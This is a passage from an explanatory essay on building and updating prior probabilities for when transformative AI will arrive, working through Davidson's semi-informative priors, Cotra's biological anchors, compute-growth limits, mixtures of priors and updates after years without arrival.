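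He then needs a first-trial probability for the new kind of trial, a 1% increase in research effort. He starts from the calendar-year value, 1/300, and assumes it applies to a field whose research effort grows by 4.3% a year, the average growth in the effective number of American researchers from 1930 to 2014. He sets the probability per 1% increase so that a field growing at that rate gets the same forecast as it does with calendar-year trials, and a faster-growing field gets a higher one.

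For AI he uses 11%, based mainly on the number of peer-reviewed papers. Each calendar year then contains about two and a half times as many trials as a year in a typical field. The 64 years to 2020 count as about 160 typical years, and the sixteen years to 2036 as about 40. With one virtual success, the probability of AGI by 2036 is

40 / (299 + 160 + 40) = 8%

compared with 4% for calendar years. For the ten years after 2026, the same inputs give about 5% instead of 2.6%. Having two and a half times as many trials only doubles the forecast, because the past now contains more failures as well.

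The growth rates are rough. Davidson found no direct count of AI researchers over time, and his sources give rates from 3% to 21% a year. That range would put the forecast for 2036 between 3.2% and 11%. If he used 8.6% as the typical growth of a research field, the central figure would drop from 8% to 5.1%. Someone who already had a fast-growing field in mind when they chose 1/300 shouldn't make the adjustment, since they would be counting the growth twice.

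### Compute trials

Davidson's other kind of trial is a 1% increase in the largest amount of compute that anyone has used to develop an AI system. To set the first-trial probability, he has to convert growth in compute into equivalent growth in research. OpenAI had found that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given performance on an image-recognition test by a factor of 44 in seven years. That is about five and a half doublings of efficiency, while total researcher-years roughly doubled. Davidson therefore treats five doublings of compute as equivalent to one doubling of research.

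At this rate, a tenfold increase in compute counts as about eleven years of typical research. He starts from the compute a dollar would buy in 1956 and ends with the compute used for OpenAI's GPT-3 in 2020, an increase of nearly 18 orders of magnitude. For the years to 2036, he assumes that the price of compute falls a hundredfold and that the largest training run costs either $100 million or $100 billion. The probability of AGI by 2036 is 7% under the lower spending assumption and 13% under the higher one.

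He bases three other priors over compute on biology. One assumes an even chance of AGI by 10^24 operations, his estimate of what a human brain performs in thirty years. Another assumes an even chance by 10^41, an estimate of the computation in all animals' nervous systems over evolution. This second prior starts counting failures only at 10^21, which is two weeks of brain activity, because developers would presumably have to run an AGI for at least that long to debug it. The third is log-uniform between 10^21 and 10^41, with a 20% probability reserved for larger amounts.

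| Prior over compute | AGI by 2036 if the largest run costs $100 million | AGI by 2036 if it costs $100 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Exchange rate with research | 7% | 13% |
| Even chance by 10^24 operations | 8.9% | 16% |
| Even chance by 10^41 operations, counting from 10^21 | 13% | 22% |
| Log-uniform from 10^21 to 10^41 | 15% | 29% |
| Average | 11% | 20% |

Giving the two spending assumptions equal weight produces his central estimate of 15%. This is higher than the other estimates only partly because of fast growth in compute. The exchange rate alone gives about 10%, and much of the rest comes from the two priors that start at 10^21 operations. The prior with an even chance by 10^41 gives a higher probability by 2036 than the one with an even chance by 10^24, even though 10^41 is vastly more compute. In 2020 the field had only recently passed 10^21, so a forecaster who counts from there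 has seen few failures.

A forecaster who is confident about an upper limit should use the log-uniform prior, as Davidson recommends. His trial method has a heavy tail and can't spread probability evenly up to a limit. If someone applies it from 10^20 operations and requires a 90% chance of success by 10^40, more than half the probability falls below 10^23.

Compute has since grown much faster than Davidson's cautious assumption, under which a $100 million run in 2036 would have used about 2,000 times as much compute as GPT-3. Grok 4 used about 1,700 times as much in 2025. In five years, the field went through nearly all the trials that he had assumed would take until 2036, without producing AGI. It is now going through more at several times the rate he assumed.

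### Cotra's biological anchors

The best-known prior over compute comes from a 2020 report by Ajeya Cotra, then Davidson's colleague at Open Philanthropy. Scott Alexander summarises the report in *Biological Anchors*, on his blog Astral Codex Ten. Cotra asked how much compute it would take to train a transformative system with the algorithms of 2020, and gave six estimates drawn from biology.

Three of them start from the brain, which probably performs about 10^15 operations a second. Cotra assumed that an artificial network would need ten times as many, and estimated the compute needed to train it from the observed relation between network size and training compute. The estimate also depends on the horizon, which is how long the system has to act before it can learn whether it did well.

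| Anchor | Operations | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Learning during one human lifetime | 10^24 | 5% |
| Brain-sized network, horizon of minutes | 10^30 | 20% |
| Brain-sized network, horizon of hours | 10^33 | 30% |
| Brain-sized network, horizon of years | 10^36 | 15% |
| Network with as many parameters as the human genome | 10^33 | 10% |
| All of evolution | 10^41 | 10% |

Each anchor is the centre of a wide distribution, and the prior is the weighted average of these distributions. The weights add up to 90%, so the remaining 10% of the probability is not assigned to any anchor.

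A run of 10^33 operations would have cost about ten quadrillion dollars in 2020. Cotra expected three trends to make such a run affordable. Better algorithms would halve the required compute every two to three years, and the price of compute would halve every two and a half years. Spending on the largest run would reach $1 billion in 2025 and then double every two years, up to about 1% of a country's output. Together, these assumptions gave a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100.

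The anchors span 17 orders of magnitude, yet four of the six give dates within twenty years of 2050. Alexander found this suspicious, but fast growth partly explains the clustering. Cotra's assumptions implied that effective compute, which is compute multiplied by the gains from better algorithms, would grow about 3.6-fold a year. At that rate, it would grow by 17 orders of magnitude in only 31 years. Alexander also tried his own weights, with more pessimistic assumptions about spending, economic growth and the price of compute and a more optimistic one about algorithms. The median moved only from 2052 to about 2065.

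### Do the anchors tell us anything about AI?

In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, the dialogue in which Humbali appears, Yudkowsky (2021) rejects the whole method. A human brain runs on about 20 watts, but no one concludes that AGI will arrive when computers can draw 20 watts, because computers use energy differently from brains. They also use computation differently, so he thinks the number of operations a brain performs is no better a guide than its power consumption. He argues that the better its designers understand intelligence, the less compute AGI will need, so the requirement could be anywhere from modest to enormous.

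Holden Karnofsky, who led Open Philanthropy, had mentioned a similar possibility in his summary of Cotra's report, as one reader of Yudkowsky's dialogue pointed out. Ingenuity might produce transformative AI by a route the anchors don't describe. This is difficult to include in the model because one would have to add a factor for how much an unknown method reduces the required compute, and nearly all the uncertainty would then come from that factor.

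Carl Shulman, a researcher who replied beneath the dialogue, defended the emphasis on compute. Over the history of AI, compute has grown by many orders of magnitude and human research effort by only a few, so he thinks hardware explains more of the progress. Paul Christiano gave some evidence from chess. With modern algorithms, a program could have won the 1995 computer championship using about a fiftieth of the winner's compute, whereas modern hardware would have cut the cost of winning by a factor of well over a thousand. But he added that algorithms contribute more than hardware to reaching the standard of 2015, because the old programs can't make use of the amount of compute they would need.

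That last point supports Yudkowsky more than Shulman. If each algorithm stops improving beyond a certain amount of compute, an estimate based on the algorithms of 2020 may not apply to their successors. Vanessa Kosoy, another participant, argued that the anchors could still serve as upper bounds. If researchers reliably find the best available algorithm for the compute they have, they should match the brain once they have as much compute as biology used, or sooner if biology was inefficient. But an upper bound gives little guidance on how to spread probability below it, and the near-term probability depends on that spread.

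Daniel Kokotajlo agreed that the brain-sized network deserves little weight, but pointed out that Cotra's framework doesn't depend on it. A forecaster can keep her method of converting compute into dates and enter their own distribution over the orders of magnitude of compute required, as he does. He thought 10^35 operations would probably be enough for transformative AI with 2020 algorithms, while Cotra gave this about a 50% chance. He based his estimate on what people could build with that much compute.

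This answers the objection to biology, but the forecaster must then estimate the required compute unaided, which is the hardest part of the problem. In the worked example, lowering the upper bound from 10^42 to 10^37 raised the probability for the next year from 4.7% to 7.0%. A forecaster who gives up the anchors needs another reason to choose one of these bounds over the other.

### What went wrong with the 2052 median

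In 2022 Cotra moved her own median to 2040. Alexander revisited her report in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026) and concluded that a forecast centred on the 2050s was no longer plausible. He blames the growth assumptions rather than the anchors. He cites John Crox's comparison, based on Epoch AI's data, showing that effective compute grew 10.7-fold a year instead of the 3.6-fold Cotra had assumed. She was close on spending and the price of compute but greatly underestimated algorithmic progress. She expected algorithms to become about 30% more efficient each year, and they became about three times as efficient.

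That estimate came mostly from a single paper on image recognition. Later research found that measured progress can differ tenfold between easy tasks and frontier ones, and the paper's task had become easy. Cotra had also adjusted the paper's rate downwards, and had written that she spent less time on algorithms than on any other main part of the model.

If effective compute grows 3.6-fold a year from GPT-3's level, it reaches Kokotajlo's 10^35 operations in about 2041, compared with about 2031 at 10.7-fold growth. Crox also put the new figures into Davidson's 2023 model, which builds on Cotra's and adds the effect of AI speeding up its own development. The model's median date for AGI moved from 2043 to 2030.

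Scott Alexander, writing in Astral Codex Ten, treats this as a partial vindication, since correcting one or two numbers produces a forecast that matches current opinion. But current opinion is itself a set of forecasts, so agreement with it doesn't show that the anchors were right. Alexander is more convincing when he says that progress has followed compute fairly smoothly and that the new paradigm Yudkowsky expected has not appeared. He also notes that Yudkowsky's dates never relied only on a new paradigm. Yudkowsky argued that if existing methods were going to take until the 2050s, people would probably find better ones first.

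Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, pointed out that Cotra was very uncertain about the required compute but entered the rates of progress in prices and algorithms as single numbers. Her model therefore gave less than 10% probability to dates as early as today's typical median forecast. Any prior that converts inputs into dates also needs to include uncertainty about how fast those inputs will grow.

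### How fast compute can keep growing

A training run can use more compute by using more chips, using better chips or running for longer. Epoch AI finds that the length of frontier runs has grown about 1.4-fold a year since 2020. Runs of more than about nine months make little economic sense, and on current trends the longest will reach that limit around 2027. If nothing replaced the growth from longer runs, fivefold annual growth in compute would slow to about 3.6-fold, and the probability for the next year in the worked example would fall from 4.7% to 3.7%. Developers could make up the difference by using more chips.

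The world's supply of AI chips is growing more slowly than the largest training runs. According to Epoch AI, the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has risen about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, after roughly sixfold growth in 2023. There are signs of a further slowdown, but they aren't statistically significant. For now, the leading companies can outgrow the industry by taking a larger share of the chips. Epoch AI expects OpenAI's and Anthropic's computing capacity to grow about fourfold in a year. Its data also show that the record for a single data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024. The leading companies can't increase their share forever, and once they stop, their capacity can grow only as fast as the industry's. Growth of 2.5-fold a year would give 2.7% in the worked example.

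Power and money also limit how fast compute can grow. OpenAI had 1.9 gigawatts of data-centre capacity in 2025 and forecasts capacity in the low double digits for 2027. If that means 12 gigawatts, three more years of growth at the same rate would bring one company to nearly 190 gigawatts, well over a third of the average electricity consumption of the United States. In June 2026 Epoch AI projected that the capital spending of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter of that year, after which they would have to draw on savings or outside finance. Even so, Epoch AI thinks current trends in training will probably last until 2030.

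### Whether the annual chance will fall when growth slows

If arrival depends on inputs, and inputs can't keep growing this fast, transformative AI may be more likely in the next few years than in the years after. Suppose compute grows fivefold a year until the end of 2030, and only 1.4-fold a year after that because spending has levelled off. In the worked example, the hazard rate rises from 4.7% in 2027 to 5.4% in 2030, because each year without transformative AI rules out smaller amounts of compute as sufficient. In 2031 it drops to 1.3%. The years 2027 to 2030 account for 19 of the 25 percentage points in the near-term probability. If transformative AI hasn't arrived by the start of 2031, the probability that it arrives in the next ten years is only 13%.

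One reply is that algorithms are improving too. If they keep becoming three times as efficient each year, effective compute, which now grows about fifteenfold a year, would still grow more than fourfold a year after spending levelled off. Measured in orders of magnitude, growth would then fall by a little under half instead of about three quarters, and the hazard rate would fall by the same proportion. This reply assumes that algorithms can improve without more hardware. Shulman thinks much of their progress depends on hardware, because researchers with more compute can run more experiments and can develop methods that work only at large scale. If he is right, progress in algorithms will slow too.

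AI systems could also take over some of the research, as in Davidson's 2023 model. Research effort might then grow faster just as spending levels off, and the hazard rate might not fall.

The argument also assumes that the required compute may be only slightly more than the field already uses. If transformative AI needs at least 10^30 operations, four more years of fivefold annual growth would not quite reach that minimum. Under the same spending assumptions, the near-term probability is 6%, all of it in the years after growth has slowed.

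## Combining several priors and checking the result

For the next ten years, Davidson's central calendar-year prior gives a probability of 2.6%, Laplace's rule gives 12%, and a prior over compute gives 25% if spending on training runs levels off after 2030. A forecaster who finds all three reasonable doesn't have to choose between them. They can give each prior a weight, with the weights adding up to 100%, and average the probabilities. The result is a mixture:

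P(arrival within T years) = w₁ × P₁(T) + w₂ × P₂(T) + w₃ × P₃(T)

The table shows this calculation at the end of 2026 for a forecaster who trusts the calendar-year prior most. The compute prior is log-uniform from 10^27 to 10^42 operations, with compute growing fivefold a year for four years and about 1.4-fold a year after that. For simplicity, the example treats AGI and transformative AI as the same event.

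| Prior | Weight | 1 year | 3 years | 10 years | 30 years | 100 years | Median wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calendar years, first-trial probability 1/300 | 50% | 0.3% | 0.8% | 2.6% | 7.5% | 21% | 369 years |
| Laplace's rule from 1956 | 20% | 1.4% | 4.1% | 12% | 30% | 58% | 71 years |
| Compute | 30% | 4.7% | 14% | 25% | 45% | 100% | 34 years |
| Mixture | | 1.8% | 5.4% | 11% | 23% | 52% | 83 years |

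The compute prior has 30% of the weight but accounts for two thirds of the mixture's near-term probability. It gives transformative AI a 25% chance of arriving in the next decade, so it contributes about 7.5 percentage points. The forecaster would still be at 7.5% even if the other two priors ruled out the next decade completely. To get below 1%, they would have to cut the compute prior's weight to less than 4%, which means being more than 96% sure that it is the wrong way to think about the question.

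Averaging the medians doesn't have this property. With the same weights, the three medians average 209 years, while the mixture's median is 83. A Pareto-type prior with a median of 209 years (a = 1 and b = 209) would give a near-term probability of 4.6%, less than half the mixture's, because the calendar-year prior's long median dominates the average. Medians also can't be averaged if one of the candidates puts more than half its probability on "never", because that candidate has no median.

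Some forecasters average the log odds instead of the probabilities, which gives a near-term probability of 7.4% in the example. This can be a sensible way to combine several people's opinions, but one extreme prior can override the rest. If any prior with positive weight gave the next decade a probability of zero, the combined probability would be zero too. A forecaster who thinks one of several priors is right, but doesn't know which, should average the probabilities, because the rules of probability require it.

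### Choosing the weights

Davidson weights his calendar-year, researcher-year and compute priors equally, based on three considerations. First, a prior that relies on speculative reasoning should get less weight, which counts against compute. Second, a prior that uses more information about what goes into AI research should get more weight, which favours compute and researcher-years. Third, someone whose first-trial probability already allows for fast growth should prefer calendar years. He found the first two about equally persuasive and thought the third didn't apply to him.

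Equal weights are less neutral than they seem, because the result depends on how one lists the candidates, just as a uniform prior depends on how one lists the outcomes. With equal weights on the three priors in the table, the near-term probability is 13%. A second compute prior, with an upper bound of 10^37 operations, gives 37% on its own. Adding it and weighting all four equally raises the mixture to 19%, mainly because compute now has half the weight instead of a third. It is better to divide the weight among the kinds of prior first and then among the versions of each kind, which gives 15%.

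The same problem arises when a forecaster combines published reports that share assumptions or authors. *Red-teaming Holden Karnofsky's AI timelines* examines a forecast that Karnofsky based on a table of nine pieces, six of which concerned analyses from Open Philanthropy, his own organisation. It suggests that he state how much weight he gave each source, which would let readers see how far the forecast depended on one group's work.

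### Changing the weights after failures

A forecaster who holds several priors should also shift weight towards those that made the absence of AGI to date more probable. For example, a forecaster might start with equal weights on first-trial probabilities of 1/100 and 1/1,000. The chance of no AGI by the end of 2020 was 61% under the higher value and 94% under the lower one. Updating on this moves the weights to 39% on the higher value and 61% on the lower, which reduces the forecast probability of AGI by 2036 from 5.2% to 4.4%.

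This reweighting is necessary even though each prior has already taken the failures into account. Davidson thought it was optional until he worked out what happens without it. Suppose a red button either makes a sound on a random half of presses or never makes a sound. Someone who gives each possibility 50%, and never changes those weights, expects a sound with 25% probability at every press. They therefore put the chance of hearing nothing in three presses at 0.75³, or about 42%. But they are also 50% sure that the button can't make a sound, so the chance of hearing nothing must be at least 50%. Someone with these inconsistent probabilities would accept a series of bets that is certain to lose money.

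The effect is largest for priors under which success was likely long ago. In one of Davidson's tests, a compute prior that gives great importance to hardware and a cautious calendar-year prior each start with half the weight. By 2020 the compute prior's share has fallen to 23%, and the forecast for 2036 is 8.3% instead of 13%. A prior whose count of failures began only recently loses no weight. In the same test, the share of the prior based on evolution, which starts at 10^21 operations, rises from 50% to 55%.

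The weights in the worked example were for 2026 and already took the failures into account. If the forecaster had meant them as weights for 1956, they would have to update them. Laplace's rule gave only a 1.4% chance of no AGI by now, so its weight falls from 20% to less than 0.5%. The calendar-year prior's weight rises to 65%, and the compute prior's rises to 34%, assuming that the compute prior's range originally started at 10^21 operations. The near-term probability falls only from 11% to 10%. Laplace's rule contributes about 2.4 percentage points less, but the other two priors, with their higher weights, together contribute about 1.5 points more.

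### The chance that it never arrives

None of the three priors in the example allows for transformative AI never arriving. A forecaster can add this possibility as another component that puts no probability on any date. Giving it a weight of 10% reduces the probability of arrival by any given date by a tenth. The near-term probability falls from 11% to 10%, but the median wait rises from 83 to 126 years. A substantial chance that transformative AI never arrives is therefore a weak reason to expect nothing in the next decade, though it can raise the median by decades.

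The weight on AGI being impossible grows with each year of failure, and how fast it grows depends on how easy AGI would otherwise have been. Davidson gave impossibility a 20% weight in 1956 and combined it with different first-trial probabilities:

| First-trial probability if AGI is possible | AGI by 2036, ignoring impossibility | AGI by 2036, with 20% on impossibility in 1956 | Weight on impossibility by the end of 2020 |
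|---|---|---|---|
| 1/1,000 | 1.5% | 1.2% | 21% |
| 1/300 | 4.2% | 3.2% | 23% |
| 1/50 | 12% | 7.9% | 37% |
| 1/10 | 18% | 5.9% | 67% |

Someone who thought in 1956 that AGI would be easy if it was possible at all should now be fairly sure that it is impossible. They would then give a lower forecast for 2036 than someone who started with a first-trial probability of 1/50. Davidson finds it implausible that 64 years of failure could change anyone's view so much, and he takes this as a strong reason to prefer first-trial probabilities below 1/20.

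Human intelligence is good evidence that general intelligence is possible, and Davidson's central weight on impossibility is only 10%. Part of that 10% represents a different view, that AGI needs so many independent breakthroughs that a hundred years of work would almost certainly fail.

"Never" also includes cases where transformative AI is possible but people decide not to build it, or civilisation collapses first. Past failures are no evidence for a future ban or collapse, so the weight on these possibilities shouldn't rise in the way the table shows. A forecaster who groups them with impossibility and raises the total weight after each failure will end up too pessimistic.

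### Davidson's final estimate

Davidson's forecast is a mixture of this kind. He also calculated a low version, using several inputs that all lowered the forecast, and a high version, using several that all raised it.

| | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-trial probability per calendar year | 1/1,000 | 1/300 | 1/100 |
| Weight on priors with a late starting point | 0% | 15% | 80% |
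| Initial weight on calendar years | 50% | 30% | 10% |
| Initial weight on researcher-years | 30% | 30% | 40% |
| Initial weight on compute | 0% | 30% | 40% |
| Initial weight on AGI being impossible | 20% | 10% | 10% |
| Annual growth in research effort to 2036 | 7% | 11% | 16% |
| Cost of the largest training run in 2036 | | $1 billion | $100 billion |
| AGI by 2036 | 1% | 8% | 18% |
| AGI by 2100 | 5% | 20% | 35% |

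More than half of the central 8% comes from the estimate based on compute. His separate estimates for 2036 are 4% with calendar years, 8% with researcher-years and 15% with compute. Weighting each at 30% gives 8.1%, of which compute supplies 4.5 points. The full calculation, which also reweights the components after each failure, gives 7.5%. A reader who thinks compute is little help in predicting AGI should therefore expect a much lower figure than 8%, even if they accept everything else in the report.

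The central estimate implies an average hazard rate of about 0.5% a year until 2036 and about 0.2% a year for the rest of the century. The rate falls partly because Davidson assumes that research effort grows at only 4.3% a year after 2036 and that spending on the largest training run stays constant. The weights also keep moving towards priors that make a long wait more likely, and towards the hypothesis that transformative AI is impossible.

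He set the weights by intuition, and he calls the low and high versions quite extreme because each combines several cautious or several bold choices. The range of 1% to 18% is useful for seeing how much the answer changes when a reasonable person changes the inputs. It would be a mistake to read it as a statistical interval, because nobody has tested how often ranges made this way contain the truth.

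### Ord's case for broad timelines

A combined prior can also include other forecasters' distributions. In Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, Ord starts his case for a wide distribution from the lasting disagreement among experts. Anyone with a narrow range of dates must be nearly certain that equally well-informed people who disagree with them are wrong. But Ord says that in such disagreements, the other person sees more clearly about half the time. The experts also come from different fields, and no single person is well placed to judge everything they know.

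He adds that many of these experts have broad distributions themselves. Daniel Kokotajlo is known for expecting AI very soon, and the single most likely year in his distribution for AI that matches top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks is 2028. But he gives only a 27% chance of its arrival by then. His distribution has a long tail to the right, as Ord's own does:

| | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
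|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo, AI at least as good as top human experts | 2027 (1 year) | 2030 (4 years) | After 2050 (about 25 years) |
| Ord, AI that could take over and is doubling the rate of progress | 2029 (3 years) | 2038 (12 years) | About 2126 (100 years) |

Kokotajlo's and Ord's distributions of waiting times are surprisingly similar in shape, and multiplying each of Kokotajlo's waits by three or four roughly produces Ord's. The 2023 forecasts by Kokotajlo, Ajeya Cotra and Ege Erdil of when AI could replace 99% of fully remote jobs also had the same shape, stretched by different amounts. Ord suggests that a mixture of those three is a reasonable prior. Since 2023, Kokotajlo has moved his dates later and Erdil has moved his earlier.

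All these distributions are posteriors, because the forecasters have already accounted for what current AI systems can do. Someone who used Ord's 2038 median as a prior and then updated on recent progress would count that progress twice. The shape of the distributions is more useful than their dates, because evidence about current systems mostly moves a distribution along the scale of waiting times, and people with very different evidence have ended up with similar shapes. Those shapes support a prior that spans more than one order of magnitude and has a long right tail.

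The distributions also show how the hazard rate might change. Ord gives transformative AI a 10% chance within three years and about a 20% chance within five. These figures, together with his median and his 90% date, imply a hazard rate of about 3% a year at first, 6% to 7% a year from the fifth year to the twelfth, and an average of 2% a year after that. Kokotajlo's figures for American presidential terms (28% in the current one, 35% in the next and 13% in the one after) imply a similar rise and fall, from about 11% a year to 15% and then 10%. Pareto-type priors can't produce this shape, because their hazard rate falls from the beginning. Priors that require several breakthroughs can, and so can priors over compute while compute is growing quickly.

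However, a distribution's breadth alone doesn't determine the near-term probability. Ord's 80% interval covers a 33-fold range of waiting times. A distribution with an 80% interval from 10 to 330 years is just as broad on this scale, but it gives a 10% chance of arrival in the next ten years, whereas Ord's gives over 40%. Expert disagreement is a reason to widen a distribution, but it helps locate the centre only to the extent that one trusts the experts. How much to trust them is disputed. Forecasters read each other's work, so they may share mistakes, and some of their disagreement comes from forecasting different events.

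A reader of the Forethought essay raised a related objection on LessWrong. Ord gives three examples of transformative AI: systems that could take over from humanity, systems that have made half of all people permanently unemployable, and systems that have doubled the rate of technological progress. The reader thought that these could arrive years apart and would need three separate but related distributions. Another reader replied that they would probably arrive close together, because AI that had achieved the last two would be speeding up the conceptual side of AI research more than a hundredfold. If the first reader is right, a mixture of forecasts for all three is too broad for any one of them.

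### Whether the early years deserve more attention

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, accepted much of the essay but argued in a reply that most people should still focus on early arrival. He gives about a 25% chance that AI research will be fully automated within two and a half years and 50% within five. He also thinks that work aimed at early arrival does more good if arrival is early than other work does if it is late, because if AI comes early, fewer people will have worked on the problem, the world will have changed less and the danger will be greater. He expects such work to remain fairly useful if AI takes longer.

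Suppose transformative AI has a 20% chance of arriving within five years, and an hour of work is worth three times as much if it does. Early arrival then accounts for 3 × 20 / (3 × 20 + 80), or 43%, of the expected value of that hour. A person can accept Ord's distribution and still spend a share of their time on early arrival that is more than twice its probability.

The factor of three is open to dispute. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a rough research note, accepts that neglect and the risk of AI takeover are important, but says the usual argument leaves out major considerations in favour of longer timelines. Ord told Robert Wiblin in an interview that work on short timelines has special advantages, but that he still wants a balanced portfolio.

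This is a dispute about value, which is mainly what matters for the choice of prior. Someone who prepares for 2028 because it would be the most dangerous year for AI to arrive hasn't given a reason to think it will arrive then. If they raise their probability for 2028 because of the danger and then multiply it by the stakes, they count the stakes twice.

### Keeping a set of priors

A mixture produces a single probability, which doesn't show how firmly the forecaster holds it. A person may give a coin a 50% chance of landing heads because they have tossed it a thousand times, or because they know nothing about it. Some philosophers and statisticians therefore recommend imprecise probability, which represents a belief with a set of distributions instead of one. A forecaster who can't find a reason to prefer a first-trial probability of 1/300 to one of 1/400 keeps both. Someone who kept everything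 in Davidson's preferred range, from 1/1,000 to 1/100, would report a near-term probability of 0.9% to 5.6%.

Reporting a range of probabilities is more candid than giving a single figure, but it can leave decisions open. Suppose a precaution is worth taking only if the near-term probability is above 2.5%. If some priors in the set give a probability above 2.5% and others give one below it, the forecaster needs a further rule, such as choosing the action they would regret least in the worst case, and different rules lead to different decisions. Critics also point out that the ends of the range are as hard to justify as a single number.

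A more technical problem is that a forecaster who keeps a very wide set of priors hardly learns from evidence. Davidson's formula for the chance of success in the next year is 1/(N + n/v). Suppose a forecaster is sure that N is 100, a first-trial probability of 1%, but has no idea how many virtual successes, v, to assume, so they keep every positive value. Before any research, all their priors give a chance of 1%. After seventy failures, the priors no longer agree, and range from almost 0% for a tiny v to almost 1% for a huge v. If the forecaster also keeps every N from 2 upward, the range is 0% to 50% before the first trial and stays the same after any number of failures.

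If a set of priors contains every probability between zero and one, positive evidence does not change its range either. A Bayes factor of 100 raises a near-term probability of 1% to about 50%, but it leaves sufficiently small probabilities close to zero, so the set's lower bound stays at zero.

The range does narrow with evidence if the set of priors is smaller. With N between 100 and 1,000 and v between 0.5 and 1, the probability for the next year initially ranges from 0.1% to 1%, and after seventy failures it ranges from 0.09% to 0.59%. A forecaster can also weight the priors, update the weights and drop the priors that have predicted badly, but this involves most of the steps of building a mixture. A reasonable compromise is to use the mixture for decisions and report the range alongside it, so that readers can see how much the mixture's estimate depends on the choice of components.

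### Checks on the finished prior

A prior whose median looks reasonable can still imply things you don't believe. These five checks use the worked mixture as an example, with its 2026 weights unless stated otherwise.

1. Read off the probabilities for 1, 3, 10, 30 and 100 years and for "never". This reveals a hidden end date or a missing possibility. The mixture gives 1.8%, 5.4%, 11%, 23%, 52% and, before the forecaster adds a component for it, 0% for "never". The compute prior is also certain of arrival within 83 years, because it treats 10^42 operations as a hard limit and assumes that compute will keep getting cheaper at the same rate until then. Anyone who doubts either assumption should set some of its probability aside.

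2. Restate each probability as a bet. This reveals numbers that the forecaster has calculated but doesn't believe. Money may be worth much less after transformative AI arrives, so it is better to compare two ways of winning the same prize today. Imagine an urn with 100 balls, 11 of them red, and a truthful oracle who knows whether transformative AI will arrive within ten years. If the forecaster would much rather win on a red ball than on the oracle answering yes, 11% is too high for them. A person with a uniform prior over a thousand years has to be indifferent when the urn contains a single red ball, and many people who claim to have no idea would choose the oracle.

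3. Change the units and the bounds. This reveals conclusions that come from an arbitrary choice. Switching the calendar-year prior from yearly to monthly trials makes almost no difference if the forecaster keeps the same chance of success over the first century. Raising the compute prior's upper bound from 10^42 to 10^52 operations lowers the near-term probability from 11% to 8%. Raising its lower bound from 10^27 to 10^30 lowers it to 5.6%. Half of the mixture's near-term probability therefore depends on whether slightly more compute than today's might be enough.

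4. Apply the same recipe to other awaited technologies. This reveals a method that is too generous, or too strict, about ambitious projects in general. A reader of *Report on semi-informative priors for AI timelines* suggested medicine that extends life faster than people age, mind reading, fully immersive virtual reality and highly accurate forecasts more than ten years ahead. If people had worked seriously on each of the four for seventy years, and their prospects were independent, Laplace's rule would give a 41% chance of at least one within a decade. The calendar-year prior would give 10%. The recipe also has to suit the event. Davidson thinks his method could apply to the question of when the United States will cease to be the strongest power, but not to the next British election, which has a deadline, and not very usefully to a settlement on Mars, which people would see coming years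 ahead.

5. Ask what the prior would have said in 1960 and in 2000. This reveals a forecast that looks moderate only because of when one makes it. With the weights as they stood in 1956, and updated since, the mixture gives the following ten years 5% at the end of 1960 and 2% at the end of 2000, compared with 10% now. These figures are believable, but at the start of 1956 the mixture would have given AGI a 20% chance within a decade, nearly all of it from Laplace's rule. The same check catches a log-uniform prior that always counts from the present, since its forecast would have been no different in 1960 or 2000.

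## Updating when years pass without transformative AI

Two people who both give transformative AI an even chance of arriving within fifty years can update in opposite directions if the first twenty-five pass without it. One may now think it more likely to arrive in the following decade, while the other thinks it less likely. Both can be reasoning correctly, because priors with the same median can have different shapes.

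### Four priors with a median of fifty years

To update on non-arrival, one removes the probability that the prior gave to the years that have passed and rescales the rest. If S(t) is the probability of waiting longer than t years, the chance of arrival in the next ten years, after s years without it, is

1 − S(s + 10) / S(s)

| Prior | Near-term probability at the start | After 25 years without arrival | After 75 years without arrival | Median date, judged after 25 years |
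|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform over 100 years | 10% | 13% | 40% | Year 63 |
| Exponential | 13% | 13% | 13% | Year 75 |
| Pareto-type (a = 1, b = 50) | 17% | 12% | 7% | Year 100 |
| Log-normal (sigma = 1) | 5% | 15% | 13% | Year 68 |

Under the uniform prior, the probability that transformative AI arrives in the next 10 years is 10/100 at the start, 10/75 after 25 years without it and 10/25 after 75. The hazard rate rises from 1% a year to 4% because each year's 1% becomes a larger share of the remaining probability. This prior suits someone who knows of a deadline, as a bus passenger does. Few people know of one for AI, although a prior over compute with a hard upper limit implies one.

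For the exponential prior, S(t) is 2^(−t/50), so the chance of transformative AI in the next ten years is always 1 − 2^(−10/50), or 13%. The hazard rate stays at 1.4% a year. Someone with this prior is certain how hard the problem is and thinks that only luck determines the date. They learn nothing about the rate from twenty-five years of failure because they were already certain of it.

Under the Pareto-type prior, the probability that transformative AI has not arrived after t years is S(t) = 50/(50 + t). The chance that it arrives within the next ten years is 10/60 at the start, 10/85 after 25 years without it, and 10/135 after 75. Over those 75 years, the hazard rate falls from 2% a year to 0.8%. This prior assumes that the annual chance is constant but unknown, so each year without transformative AI is some evidence that the chance is low.

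A log-normal prior makes the logarithm of the wait follow a normal distribution. With a median of 50 years and a sigma of 1, the wait has roughly a two-thirds chance of being between 18 and 136 years. The probability that it exceeds t years is S(t) = 1 − Φ(ln(t/50)), where Φ is the cumulative standard normal distribution. The chance of arrival in the first ten years is Φ(ln 0.2), or 5.4%. S(25) is 75.6% and S(35) is 63.9%, so after 25 years without transformative AI, the chance of arrival in the next ten is 1 − 63.9/75.6, or 15%. The hazard rate starts near zero, peaks at about 1.7% a year around year 31 and slowly declines. This prior suits someone who thinks much work remains, so the first few years are probably too early, but who would suspect a much harder problem if the work were still unfinished after a century.

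Under all four priors, each year without transformative AI moves the median arrival date later, because the update removes only early dates. The median moves by half a year under the uniform prior, one year under the exponential and two under the Pareto-type. The probability that it arrives in the following decade can rise or fall, so a forecaster who moves their median from year 50 to year 68 and also triples their near-term probability may be reasoning consistently.

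The last two priors differ most at the start (17% against 5%) and differ little 25 years later (12% against 15%). Choosing between them therefore depends mainly on whether transformative AI could be close now.

### Mixtures with an early component

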